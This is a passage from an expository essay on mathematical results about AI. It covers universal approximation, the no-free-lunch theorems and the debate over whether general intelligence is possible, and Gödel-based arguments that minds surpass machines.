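With some care, Step 1 holds for many abilities. A Chinese sentence has many good translations, so many functions would be suitable, which makes the task easier. Continuous functions can handle text even though changing one character can reverse a sentence's meaning, because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length and a continuous function can pass through any finite set of isolated points. Some network therefore approximates Sutherland's example, a function that predicts the next bit of a very smart human's response to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. Step 1 is harder to apply to open-ended abilities such as running a company for ten years, because they involve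 a long exchange with a changing world, and someone would have to bound the inputs before the theorem could apply.

Knowing that a network exists may not help anyone find it. For example, there are finitely many programs of at most 1,000 bits that take no input, so a finite table can record whether each one eventually stops, and some network reproduces this table exactly. But no procedure can produce such a network for every length limit, because that procedure would solve the halting problem.

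Size is less of an obstacle than the grid suggests if the ability has a reasonably fast program. Sutherland mentions a result from circuit complexity, the study of how many simple parts a computation needs. If a program can compute a yes-or-no function of binary inputs in at most T steps, then some network computes the same function with a size that grows no faster than T². An ability that takes a program a million steps therefore needs a network of at most 10¹² parts, up to a constant factor. This is a better argument for optimism than universal approximation, but it assumes that a fast program for the ability exists. Someone who believes that the brain works like such a program will accept this assumption, but that belief is a claim about brains and doesn't follow from the circuit result.

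Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Minimising a network's training error is NP-hard in general, meaning that a method fast enough for every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. According to Sutherland, this is true even of a single ReLU unit with the usual squared error. This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that training must fail on real data, and in practice training often succeeds. But it does rule out a general guarantee that training will find the network whose existence Cybenko proved. For example, Chiang and Cholak designed a transformer that computes parity, but its weights are probably hard to find by training on answers alone.

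Early papers sometimes blurred the distinction between whether suitable weights exist and whether a network can learn them. The abstract of Hornik's 1991 paper states that continuous mappings "can be learned" by networks, although the paper's approximation results concern only whether suitable weights exist. Hornik and colleagues wrote in 1989 that any lack of success in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a deterministic relationship between inputs and targets. That is correct, but these are the main difficulties of machine learning, so the list rules out few causes of failure.

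Even perfect training on the available examples would not be enough. Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with *n* hidden units can match any *n* data points exactly, whether the values are house prices or random numbers. One can see why by projecting the points onto a line where no two coincide and then placing one step at each point, as in the staircase. A network built this way is a lookup table, and its perfect score on the examples is no evidence that it will do well on a new one.

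Sutherland draws a stronger conclusion from the same flexibility. In the standard theory of learning, a class of classifiers is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough to find a nearly optimal member with high probability, wherever the data come from. No universal class is PAC-learnable, because for any number of examples, such a class contains classifiers that fit them all and disagree about everything else. Universality therefore rules out one kind of guarantee that learning will work, although the popular argument treats it as a reason to expect learning. This does not prove that real networks cannot learn, because universality is a property of the family of networks of all sizes, while a company trains one network of a particular size on data from a particular source.

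Universal approximation establishes a necessary condition for learning a function, that suitable weights exist. It does so for networks with enough hidden units and functions that meet its hypotheses, so Minsky and Papert's objection to certain perceptrons, that no weights would work, does not apply in these cases. Larger networks may still acquire more abilities, but the evidence for that has to come from training them.

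### Polynomials and lookup tables

Hornik and colleagues also concluded that the successes of neural networks were "not just flukes" but reflected general universal approximation capabilities. This is the weakest part of their paper, because many other methods are also universal, so universality cannot explain why neural networks do better than they do.

Karl Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. Grids of cells are also universal approximators, and so are decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of simple questions. Sutherland remarks that people seldom say decision trees can do anything, although the claim is just as true of them as of neural networks. A large enough decision tree could also predict the next bit a very smart human would produce. A UC San Diego source describes universal approximation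 as "a rather boring result" that any sufficiently nice class of functions achieves. Cybenko compared his theorem to a familiar fact about digital filters.

Polynomials and lookup tables are also universal approximators, yet nobody has built a good chatbot by fitting a single large polynomial to text. An explanation of why neural networks succeed therefore has to identify something these other methods lack. Deep networks may represent useful functions with fewer parts, as they do for the sawtooth, or training may tend to pick networks that do well on new inputs. Both ideas concern which functions a method can reach with limited resources, which universality does not address.

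### Inputs outside the range

The theorems guarantee a good approximation only on a bounded region. To infer from this that networks cannot extrapolate, meaning that they must fail on inputs beyond their training data, is to confuse that region with the one the training data covers. The region in the theorem can be as large as one likes, for example all numbers between minus a billion and a billion, while the training data may come from a small part of it. Even outside the theorem's region, a network may still approximate well, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

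Unbounded inputs require a separate theorem, and *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2024) proves several. For a wide class of activation functions, including ReLU, networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function that approaches 0 far from the origin, within the same small margin of error for all inputs. They cannot do this for some ordinary functions, such as sin(x) and eˣ, unless the activation function is tailored to them. Any finite network with a bounded activation function has bounded output, so such networks can approximate only bounded functions over the whole line.

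Depth matters more on an unbounded domain than on a bounded one. Van Nuland considers a softened version of logical AND, which is 1 when both inputs are at least 1, is 0 when either is negative, and changes continuously in between. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and a sigmoidal activation function, and we add its outputs at two opposite points very far from the origin. Each unit is fully on at one point and fully off at the other, so the total is the same for almost every direction. For the AND function, the total is 1 if both inputs are positive at one of the points, and 0 if the inputs have opposite signs at both points. The network's total must therefore be off by at least 0.5 in one of these cases, so its output is off by at least 0.25 at one of the points. Adding units doesn't fix this, but adding a second hidden layer does, and on any bounded region one hidden layer is enough.

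These limits are real, but they concern a fixed network over infinitely many inputs and do not show a general inability to extrapolate. For example, a ReLU network with ten hidden units can match x² exactly at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with straight lines in between. Its error between 0 and 1 is never more than 0.0025. The graph has no bends beyond 0.9, so it continues indefinitely with a slope of 1.9. At x = 2 the network gives 2.9 instead of 4, and at x = 10 it gives 18.1 instead of 100. More units could move the last bend to x = 1,000,000, but every finite ReLU network eventually continues in a straight line and misses x² by a growing margin.

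The same feature helps when the target is a straight line. The two-unit network 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x) equals 2x for every x. A network with a single hidden unit that uses sine as its activation function can compute sin(x) exactly for every x. Whether a network extrapolates therefore depends on how well its construction suits the target.

A network's output outside the range of its training data also depends on which weights training finds. For example, the unit 5·ReLU(x − 1) outputs 0 for every input up to 1, so adding it to the network that imitates x² changes none of the predictions between 0 and 1. At x = 2, however, it raises the network's output from 2.9 to 7.9. Neither training examples between 0 and 1 nor the universal approximation theorem can favour one of these networks over the other. The choice has to come from the learning method's inductive bias, the assumptions by which it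 prefers some explanations of its data to others.

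## No free lunch and the claim that general intelligence is impossible

We cannot use training examples between 0 and 1 to choose between the two networks that imitate x². The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this difficulty. If all possible problems count equally, then on average every learning method predicts unseen cases only as well as guessing does. Some AI researchers have concluded that general intelligence is an impossible goal. One of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

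### Two labels seen and two unseen

In a simple example, four inputs each have a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees that inputs 1 and 2 are both labelled 0 and has to predict the labels of inputs 3 and 4. The true labels could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and any learning method has to predict one of these four pairs. The table shows how many labels each prediction gets right.

| Prediction | Truth 00 | Truth 01 | Truth 10 | Truth 11 | Average |
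|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every row averages one correct label out of two. Predicting 00, which continues the pattern, does no better than predicting 11 in the belief that the zeros must run out. The same table would apply if inputs 1 and 2 had different labels, so the result holds across all 16 ways of labelling the four inputs.

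The proof depends entirely on the equal weights. If the four possibilities are equally likely, the unseen labels are like two new coin tosses, and no record of earlier tosses helps predict them. But suppose 00 has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Predicting 00 then gets 1.6 labels right on average, and predicting 11 gets only 0.4.

The same reasoning works for any finite number of inputs and labels. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove that with K possible labels and equal weights, every method has an expected error rate of (K − 1)/K on unseen inputs. If the labels are the ten digits, the expected error rate is 90%, the same as for blind guessing.

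### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, published the first of these theorems in 1996. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, gives a general statement. A target function f assigns a true label to each of finitely many inputs, and a learning algorithm turns a training set of m labelled inputs into predictions. Let C be the cost of the algorithm's errors on inputs outside the training set, and let P(C | f, m) be the probability of a given cost when the target is f. Then, for many ways of measuring cost:

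*The sum of P(C | f, m) over all target functions f is the same for every learning algorithm.*

The algorithms therefore have the same distribution of scores as well as the same average. Each row of the table contains one 2, two 1s and one 0, in a different order.

The theorem measures error only on unseen inputs because an algorithm could otherwise score well by memorising its examples. The measure must also treat all labels alike, as counting wrong answers does. Squared error does not meet this condition. If the labels 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, always guessing 1 has an average squared error of 2/3, while always guessing 0 has one of 5/3. Always guessing 1 is therefore a free lunch, although the advantage comes from guessing the middle label and not from anything in the training data.

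### Search and shuffled functions

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem about searching for the best input, such as the cheapest design for a bridge. The algorithm evaluates one input at a time, using the values so far to choose the next input without repeating any. Averaged over all functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given sequence of values. An algorithm that always climbs towards higher values is therefore no better, on average, at finding the maximum than one that always descends.

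A counting argument proves this for algorithms that make no random choices. Suppose there are N inputs and V possible values, and pick any sequence of *m* values. The algorithm always starts at the same input, and the values it has seen so far determine each input it tries next. The sequence therefore fixes the function at *m* inputs and leaves it free at the other N − *m*, so exactly Vᴺ⁻ᵐ functions produce the sequence, whichever algorithm is used.

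Wolpert and Macready count only how many different inputs an algorithm tries, not how long it takes to choose them. They also leave out methods that use information beyond the values of complete solutions. For example, the theorem doesn't cover a route planner that discards every route whose first half is already too long.

In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley sharpened the result by identifying exactly which sets of functions have this property. If the functions in a set have equal weights, all search algorithms perform equally well on the set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. For example, the four functions on four inputs that have the value 1 at one input and 0 at the rest form a closed set. An algorithm finds the 1 after 2.5 tries on average,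 whatever order it uses. If the function whose 1 is at input 4 is removed, the set is no longer closed, and the order matters. Trying inputs 1, 2 and 3 in turn takes two tries on average, while trying input 4 before them takes three.

Few sets of functions are closed under permutation. Of the 65,535 non-empty sets of yes-or-no functions on four inputs, only 31 are. Sets that describe real problems usually aren't closed. For example, neighbouring points in a landscape have similar heights, and shuffling the points destroys this pattern.

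The sharpened version holds for search but not for prediction. For example, in the set of four functions that each have a single 1, a learner whose two training examples include the 1 can infer that both unseen labels are 0.

### The argument against general intelligence

In a 2022 interview, the neuroscientist Blake Richards took the no free lunch theorem to rule out a learning algorithm that outperforms all others at every task. He granted that "every task" includes bizarre ones that nobody needs done. He suspected that no system would cover all the tasks people do want done, but said he had no proof.

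LeCun was blunter on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. According to the AI news site The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which people play poorly because they lack the memory to search through possible moves as computers do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted the practical point of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", arguing that they and large AI models approximate Turing machines and could in theory learn anything computable. He was also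 impressed that people had invented chess, even if they play it imperfectly.

LeCun and three co-authors set out the case at length two months later. The argument of Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, concerns definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and runs roughly as follows:

1. No single learning or optimisation algorithm works best for every problem.
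2. A truly general intelligence would have to handle every computable task.
3. A definition of AGI that demands true generality therefore sets an impossible goal.
4. A definition that demands less, such as matching what people can do, is not about generality and so contradicts its own name.

The paper proposes that the field instead pursue "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. The paper objects to a definition and does not argue that machines will fall short of people, so anyone who cites it as showing such a limit misreads it.

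Goldfeder and colleagues also answer Hassabis. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and interpret his notion of general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They argue that people have neither. Even if the brain were roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its finite memory, time and attention would limit it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

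This is a good reply to the claim that brains can learn anything, but Hassabis had already accepted that finite systems specialise. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a system with human breadth should be called "general", which no theorem can settle.

### Every task, or most of what matters

Step 3 of the argument is correct if general intelligence is defined demandingly enough. Most ways of labelling a large set of inputs have no more pattern than a series of coin tosses, and no system can learn to predict those. But hardly anyone defines general intelligence as success at every possible task. The paper's table lists seven definitions of AGI, with one failing for each. Infeasibility is the listed failing for only two, and one of these, from a DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, requires only "a wide range of tasks".

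The other infeasible definition is a better candidate for the argument. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as a score that covers all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much.

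The no-free-lunch theorem weights all functions equally, and Legg and Hutter's score does not, so the theorem does not imply that all agents score the same. A high score also does not require success in every environment. The weights have a finite total, so a finite number of environments account for 99.9% of it, and an agent could fail in all the rest and lose very little. That number may be astronomically large, and no computer can run AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that nobody will build a perfect scorer, but Legg and Hutter's definition is a scale, and a system can be higher or lower on it without reaching the top.

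Step 4 does not use the theorem. It objects to the word "general", and the paper defends this objection by arguing that semantics matter when people define the goal of an entire field. If the objection is correct, it is a reason to rename the goal, but it provides no new information about whether machines can reach it.

### Finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues present another argument as a reframing of the theorem. They argue that, with finite energy, an approach that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better than one that spreads its energy over infinitely many, because the second approach gives each task a share that approaches zero.

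The argument from limited resources is separate from the no free lunch theorems, which do not mention energy or memory. Wolpert and Macready explicitly set aside running time and computing machinery. In the example with four inputs, a learner with unlimited resources still gets one label out of two right on average. Conversely, a learner with limited resources faces trade-offs even if it knows exactly which problems are likely.

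Evidence supports the resource argument. When one network learns several tasks using the same parameters, training on one task can worsen performance on another. Some large models deal with this by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed specifically to predict protein structures, set a new standard of accuracy at that task. The paper concludes that an AI system that must both predict protein structures and fold laundry will not match a specialist at the first task unless it develops specialised parts of its own.

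The exception is large, because a general system can consist of specialised parts. The argument also works best for tasks that have nothing in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 50 tasks needs 49 units of a shared skill, such as reading, and one unit of a skill specific to that task. Fifty specialists then need 2,500 units in total, while one generalist needs 99. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

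A system that spreads its energy over infinitely many tasks does not have to spread it evenly. It could devote half to the most important task, a quarter to the next, and so on, and no task's share would be zero. The shares do become tiny, so the argument shows that a finite system must neglect most of an infinite list. It does not show how many tasks such a system can learn well, and it gives no reason to expect that number to be smaller for a machine than for a person.

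### The comparison with people

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines. A person asked to label inputs 3 and 4 must give one of the four predictions in the table, whether by calculation or on a hunch, and on average gets one of the two labels right. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome this consequence, since their first claim is that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.

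If the no free lunch theorem shows that general intelligence is impossible, then people lack it too. A machine could therefore lack it and still do everything people do, so the theorem gives no reason to rank machines below people.

One could resist this comparison by denying that people learn by a fixed rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that the theorems cover only rules that fully determine a conclusion from the data, and that everyday and scientific reasoning may not follow such rules. A doctor who has seen two patients also draws on years of training when she assesses a third. Her training gives her an advantage over a learner that has only the two cases, but the advantage comes from extra information about the world, which a machine can also receive.

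### A bias towards simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter object to equal weights because, under them, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. They propose giving simple functions more weight instead, in the spirit of Occam's razor.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple a string is by the length of its shortest description. A string of a million 1s has a very short description, whereas a million coin tosses probably need one about a million bits long. The Solomonoff prior adds up the weights of all programs that output a string, and each extra bit in a program halves its weight. Simple strings therefore get most of the total weight.

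Lattimore and Hutter prove that a free lunch exists under this prior. Their first result concerns labels of 0 or 1 for a very large number of inputs, all but a few of which are in the training set. The algorithm predicts 1 for the remaining inputs if every training label is 1, and otherwise uses a rule that does at least as well as chance. It does better than chance overall because "always 1" has a short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight as the number of inputs grows, while the weight of any function that is 1 throughout the training set and then changes shrinks towards zero. The advantage may be tiny, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

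A second, more useful result limits the error of an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with its examples. If the true function has a complexity of C bits, and the algorithm has the labels for a small fraction θ of *n* inputs, its error rate on the rest is at most about 2C/(θ*n*), leaving out some constants. For a function of 500 bits and a million inputs, a tenth of them labeled, the bound is about 1%.

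The guarantee requires well-chosen training data, which a random selection almost always provides. For example, suppose the inputs are the 16 binary strings from 0000 to 1111 and each string's label is its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. With a random selection of strings, the learner would probably find the right rule.

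No program can carry out this algorithm exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, although ordinary compression software gives an approximation. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, also argues that such results do not refute his theorem, because they assume a particular prior and then show that some algorithms do better under it. There is little disagreement on this point, since Lattimore and Hutter accept that simplicity is a bias, though they call it universal because it favours no particular style of structured problem over another.

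### Do real problems share a structure?

A bias towards simplicity helps in practice only if real problems are simple in the relevant sense. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024). Almost no random data can be compressed; at most one binary string in about 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real data sets, and for most of the sets the result was far smaller than a direct encoding, even counting the size of the network. This is extremely strong evidence that the labels did not come from the equal weighting in Wolpert's theorem.

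Convolutional networks are designed for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be related. In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether such networks could also learn from tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, by turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels then had no special connection, but the networks still predicted new cases well. A theoretical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

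The researchers also tested language models for a preference for simplicity. They generated number sequences from short formulas that combine the number 2 and the position *i* using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to more complex sequences, and its larger versions showed the preference more strongly.

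GPT-3 might have learned this bias from human text, which is full of regular sequences. To check, Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained copies of a smaller model, GPT-2, with random weights. Each copy generated a sequence of ten binary symbols. Sequences that repeat a short block, such as 0101010101, were again exponentially more likely than complex ones. Some of the bias is therefore present in the network's design before training.

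People often take the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that an expert has to choose a suitable method for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that software can make this choice. Suppose a program tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples held back from training and keeps the one with the fewest errors. They calculate that, with a probability above 99%, its error rate on new cases will be less than 3.4 percentage points higher than on the held-back examples, even though choosing among so many models favors lucky ones. (Their formula actually yields 2.4 points.) This bound is small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. The calculation assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-back examples.

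They also combined two image classifiers, a small one that does well on small data sets and a large one that does well on large ones. They penalized the large network's share of the decision, so the combination relied mainly on the small network unless the data justified giving the large one more weight. The combined system did well on both small and large data sets without anyone having to choose between the two networks.

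These experiments cover a small part of what people might want from AI. Researchers tend to publish data sets for problems they expect to be learnable, so highly structured problems are probably over-represented, although the tasks people care about may also be highly structured. The experiments also trained a separate network for each table, so they support the view that one learning method can suit many kinds of problem, which is a weaker claim than that one trained system can solve them all. Goldfeder and colleagues could accept the weaker claim and still recommend specialised systems.

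The no-free-lunch theorems show why every learner needs an inductive bias, though not which one to choose. Goldblum and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the theorems should play no part in discussions about which inductive biases to build into models. Their experiments are interesting because they suggest that neural networks have a bias that often fits the problem.

### Choosing the worst method on purpose

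Wolpert thinks that both people who cite his theorems and people who dismiss them pay too much attention to the equal weights given to all problems. He uses these weights as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. He starts from a formula that holds for any weights. An algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all problems f, of its performance on f times P(f), the probability of meeting f. Performance therefore depends on how well the algorithm is aligned with the problems that actually occur.

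Saying that "the real world is not uniform" does not justify a particular algorithm unless one also says how it is not uniform and why the algorithm suits it. Wolpert adds that the algorithms also perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions P(f), instead of over all functions f. Loosely speaking, the world could favour algorithm A over algorithm B in as many ways as it could favour B over A.

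His most striking example is about cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms. A scientist trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the rest and chooses the one with the fewest errors. A second scientist runs the same tests on the same candidates but chooses the one with the *most* errors, which Wolpert calls anti-cross-validation. Each procedure is a rule for turning data into predictions, so the theorem applies to both, and they do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all target functions. Wolpert admits that no scientist would want to use anti-cross-validation and that it is hard to construct a target for which it does better. He argues that the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to formalise.

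Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion that the two procedures are equally justified. They argue that averaging over all choices of P(f) still relies on the original assumption, because it gives every choice equal weight. In the example with four inputs, averaging over all ways of dividing the probability between 00, 01, 10 and 11 gives each a quarter, which reproduces the original table. Anyone who claims that all algorithms are equivalent has to justify the equal weights, and in their view Wolpert has not done so.

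They also distinguish data-only algorithms from model-dependent ones. A data-only algorithm takes only data as input, so any bias has to be built into it. Many standard methods are model-dependent, which means the user must also supply a model. This can be a set of candidate classifiers or, in cross-validation, a set of candidate algorithms, and it expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. One can then ask whether the method uses the model well.

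Cross-validation has a provable guarantee. In a simple version that trains on half the data and tests on the other half, the expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(log *m*/*n*), where *m* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of examples. With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is about two percentage points. The guarantee holds for any target, as long as the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source. Anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the highest test error, comes similarly close to the *worst* candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say they cannot imagine a condition under which anyone could prove an interesting guarantee in its favour.

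Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind also count inputs from the training set and cannot show that, for every target, one algorithm beats another on unseen inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that, in practice, error measured over all inputs is usually very close to error measured over unseen inputs alone. The guarantees are compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems in any case, because they ensure only that the chosen candidate does nearly as well as the best one, which may itself be bad. If the labels are coin tosses, every candidate is wrong about half the time on unseen inputs, so it makes no difference which one the scientist picks. When the candidates do differ, cross-validation is the better choice.

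### Every learner needs a bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a weaker statement that doesn't require equal weights: for every data-only algorithm, there is a situation in which it does badly and another data-only algorithm does well. In a textbook version of this result, any learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error of at least a quarter on some target for which another learner makes no errors. The other learner can simply give the right answers for that target, whatever data it sees. No data-only algorithm is therefore universal, and this is enough to rule out the kind of general intelligence that would succeed wherever success is possible.

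The order of "every" and "some" matters here as well. Every successful piece of learning needs some assumption that fits the problem, but it does not follow that all learning depends on a single assumption, such as "nature is uniform". The philosopher Elliott Sober found this mistake in David Hume's argument that nothing can justify reasoning from past to future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald favour a more local view, on which a weather forecaster and a linguist can each rely on assumptions about their own subject without having to prove that the universe as a whole is easy to learn.

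They do not claim that this solves Hume's problem, because each local assumption needs its own justification, which will usually rest on earlier learning. The approach is also harder to apply to deep neural networks. A user who fits a straight line to data knows the model's assumptions, but nobody can fully state those of a large network, which depend on its design and training.

People and machines learn successfully only when their inductive bias fits the world. The no free lunch theorems do not limit how many of the world's problems a single bias can fit, so measuring a particular system's breadth requires testing it on the tasks themselves.

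## Incompleteness and the claim that minds surpass machines

Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 seem to offer a reason to rank people above machines. A common argument, which most logicians reject, holds that no computer can prove every truth of arithmetic that a person can see, so the human mind cannot be a computer. Its best-known defenders are the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose.

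### Gödel's two theorems

Both theorems concern a formal system F that meets three conditions:

- A program can list F's axioms and check its proofs.
- F includes enough arithmetic. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, is more than enough.
- F is consistent.

The theorems then run:

*First theorem: some true sentence of arithmetic, G, has no proof in F.*

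*Second theorem: F cannot prove that F is consistent.*

Neither theorem holds without such conditions. A system that takes every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom is complete, but no program can list its axioms. A system for addition without multiplication can also be complete, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including G.

To construct G, Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, much as a computer stores text as digits. The claim that proof number *y* proves sentence number *x* is then a claim about two numbers, which F can check by calculation, just as it can check whether 391 is divisible by 17.

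G also has to refer to itself. It cannot simply contain its own number, because in Gödel's scheme a sentence's number is larger than any number written inside it. Gödel found a way round this. Suppose, with an invented number, that formula 500 is the following, which has a blank in it:

*F does not prove the sentence obtained by filling the blank in formula ___ with that formula's own number.*

Filling the blank with 500 gives G, which concerns the sentence obtained by filling the blank in formula 500 with the number 500. That sentence is G itself, so G is true if and only if F does not prove G. This is diagonalisation again, because in a table with a row for each formula and a column for each number, G is the entry on the diagonal where row 500 meets column 500.

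Suppose F proved G. The proof would be encoded by a number, and F could prove by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G. F would then prove "F proves G", which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

This reasoning is elementary enough to formalize in F, so F proves *"if F is consistent, then G"*. If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

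The conditional is central to the debate about minds. Someone who understands Gödel's proof knows that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove this conditional too. To know that G itself is true, which F cannot prove, the person must also know that F is consistent.

Consistency is weaker than soundness. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is, so adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a system that is consistent but proves a falsehood. This system even disproves its own Gödel sentence, which is why Gödel needed a slightly stronger condition than consistency to show that F cannot disprove G either. The arguments about minds don't use that half of his result.

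If F is consistent, however, every Π₁ sentence it proves is true. A Π₁ sentence states that every number passes a particular test that a program can carry out. If F proved a false Π₁ sentence, some number would fail the test. F could also prove that failure by calculation, so it would be inconsistent. G is a Π₁ sentence because it states that no number encodes a proof of G in F.

### Lucas's argument

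The idea is older than Lucas. The logician Emil Post wrote in 1941 that once someone has made a machine, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove" (Krajewski, 2020, *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*). But Post rejected the conclusion that man is not a machine. He wrote that it follows only that man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking he can.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, drew the stronger conclusion. His argument has five steps:

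1. A machine has finitely many parts and rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, the machine cannot produce G, the Gödel sentence of F.
4. A person can see that G is true.
5. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

In explaining the theorem, Lucas writes that a consistent system can prove nothing false. The enlarged version of PA is a counterexample, but the slip is harmless because G is a Π₁ sentence, and the claim holds for Π₁ sentences.

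Lucas compares the argument to a game against a mechanist, someone who holds that the mind is a machine. The mechanist moves first by presenting a particular machine, and Lucas then points to that machine's Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add this sentence to the machine's axioms, but the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. A routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever does not help either, because the routine is a finite rule, and the machine that includes it has its own Gödel sentence.

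Lucas claims only that minds and machines differ, and he accepts that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect. Even if his argument worked, a program could surpass people at everything except recognising its own Gödel sentence. He also allows that someone might build a mind out of "valves and relays", though he would not call the result a machine.

### People make mistakes too

Turing answered such arguments in 1950 by pointing out that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who catches one machine in an error has not beaten all machines at once.

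Lucas has a good reply to the second point. Mechanism is the view that some particular machine matches the mind, so to refute it he needs only to show that each machine fails to match it somewhere, even if the failures differ from machine to machine.

Turing's first point is harder to answer. Gödel's theorems apply only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. They are also not prepared to assert anything whatsoever, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything. But a contradiction can go unnoticed for years. Gottlob Frege's system of logic was inconsistent, and he did not derive arbitrary nonsense from it. In some logics, called paraconsistent,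 a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

Lucas adds that a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them would still be subject to Gödel's results. This is not true in general. A machine could accept every Π₁ sentence until it finds a counterexample. It would accept Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and withdraw the claim if one of them failed. Its final verdict on every Π₁ sentence, including the Gödel sentence of any system, would be correct. But no program can list these final verdicts, because the machine may later withdraw a claim it now accepts, so the theorem's first condition fails. This machine is a poor model of a mathematician, since it accepts claims without reasons, but it shows that the step from "machine" to "consistent formal system" needs an argument if the machine can withdraw claims.

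### Do we know that the system is consistent?

Putnam's other objection is to step 4. Gödel's proof establishes that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, Lucas must also know that F is consistent, which the theorem does not establish.

Goldbach's conjecture also illustrates how hard it can be to see that G is true. Let F be PA with the conjecture added as an axiom. If the conjecture is true, all of F's axioms are true, so F is consistent and G is true. If it is false, PA can verify a counterexample by calculation, so F is inconsistent and G is false. Writing down G is routine, but looking at F from outside does not help anyone see that G is true, which would require settling a problem that mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

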